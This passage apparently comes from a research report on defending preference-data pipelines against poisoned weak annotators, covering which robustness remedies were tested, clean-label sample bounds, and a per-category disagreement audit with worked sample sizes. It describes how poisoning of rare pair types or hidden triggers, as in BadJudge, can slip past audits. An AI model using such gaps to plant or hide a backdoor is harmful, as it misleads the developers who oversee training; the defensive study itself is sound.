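If safety should always come first but the examples convey this only 80% of the time, 20% of the new answers will follow the wrong concept. Refining more prompts in the same way doesn't change that share.

Refinement can still improve on the weak labels. Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that can recover the right answers by working backwards from the confusion between concepts. The procedure relies on strong assumptions, including that the strong model already knows how to answer under each concept, and they present it as an ideal that may not be practical.

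### Which remedies have faced a poisoned annotator

Of these remedies, only CW-DPO has been tested with a poisoned weak annotator, and that test showed at most partial protection. The experiments on GAPO, symmetric losses and Trim-K put wrong labels directly into the training data of the model being tested, so no annotator had learned a consistent rule from them. Tests of rDPO used either directly flipped labels or an unpoisoned annotator. Tests of RAVEN, ANCHOR and the confidence loss used unpoisoned weak models, and SAFER's clean-up test used the original human labels.

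Remedies for randomly flipped labels may matter least here, because a weak annotator already averages out much of the random noise in the human labels it was trained on.

### How many clean labels it takes to choose an annotator

A developer who suspects one annotator cannot decide whether to replace it with another just by comparing their labels. Li and Cai prove this with an example in which everything except the right answer is visible. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ each be 1 or −1 with equal probability. One supervisor gives the label $2u + z + v$ and the other gives $-2u + z - v$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$.

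If the right answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$, the student's squared error is 4.25 after learning from the first supervisor and 8.25 after learning from the second. If the right answer is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$, the two errors swap. The inputs, both sets of labels and both trained students are the same in the two cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which supervisor is better.

Comparing supervisors also can't reveal an error they share, because adding the same error to each supervisor's labels leaves the differences between them unchanged. Annotators trained on the same poisoned set could agree almost perfectly.

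Clean labels can settle the choice. With $n$ of them, the expected extra squared error from choosing imperfect weights for $m$ supervisors is at most

$$\frac{v_0^2\,d}{n}$$

where $v_0^2$ limits the average squared size of the clean labels, and $d$ is the number of independent differences between the resulting students, which is at most $m-1$. If $v_0^2$ is 1, keeping the extra error below 0.01 takes up to 200 clean labels for three supervisors and 400 for five. The size of the student doesn't enter the formula. These figures are only a rough guide for preference data, because the result assumes squared loss and a linear student.

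A random sample of clean labels can also miss rare types of preference pair. If a type makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of including none of that type ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). An attack on that type could pass unnoticed, so it's better to sample each important type separately.

### Auditing the disagreement rate by kind of pair

In a simple audit, trusted people label a sample of each kind of pair. For each kind, auditors compare how often the annotator disagrees with those labels to the rate expected from a clean annotator. Let $p_0$ be the expected rate and $p_1$ the lowest rate the audit should catch. With $n$ pairs, the standard error of a measured rate $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

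To limit false alarms to 5%, the threshold should be 1.645 standard errors above $p_0$. To catch a bad annotator 90% of the time, it should also be 1.282 standard errors below $p_1$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Afzali and colleagues' Qwen annotator disagreed with 34.7% of the human labels on clean Harmless data. To detect a rise of 10 points, to 44.7%, the formula gives

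$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.476 + 1.282 \times 0.497}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 202$$

The developer would need labels for 202 safety pairs and should investigate if the annotator disagrees with 82 or more of them. Detecting a rise of 5 points would take about 800 pairs, while detecting a rise to 60% would take only about 30.

Auditing all pairs together is much less efficient. If safety pairs are a fifth of the data, a 10-point rise in their rate raises the overall rate by only 2 points. Detecting that change from the same starting rate would take about 4,900 pairs.

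These figures assume the developer knows the clean rate. If they have to measure it by having a trusted annotator label a separate sample, each sample needs about 400 pairs. Checking many kinds at once also produces more false alarms. With ten kinds and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per kind reduces that chance to about 5% but raises the sample from 202 to about 350 pairs.

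Near-ties add noise to the audit, so it can help to keep only pairs on which several trusted reviewers agree. If a clean annotator disagreed with the reviewers on 20% of those pairs and a poisoned one on 40%, 42 pairs would be enough to tell them apart. The reviewers shouldn't come from the group that labelled the original data, because the audit can't detect a mistake the reviewers share with the annotator.

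The audit covers only the kinds of pairs that someone thought to include. An annotator with a hidden trigger, like those in *BadJudge*, could easily pass unless some of the sampled responses happened to contain that trigger.
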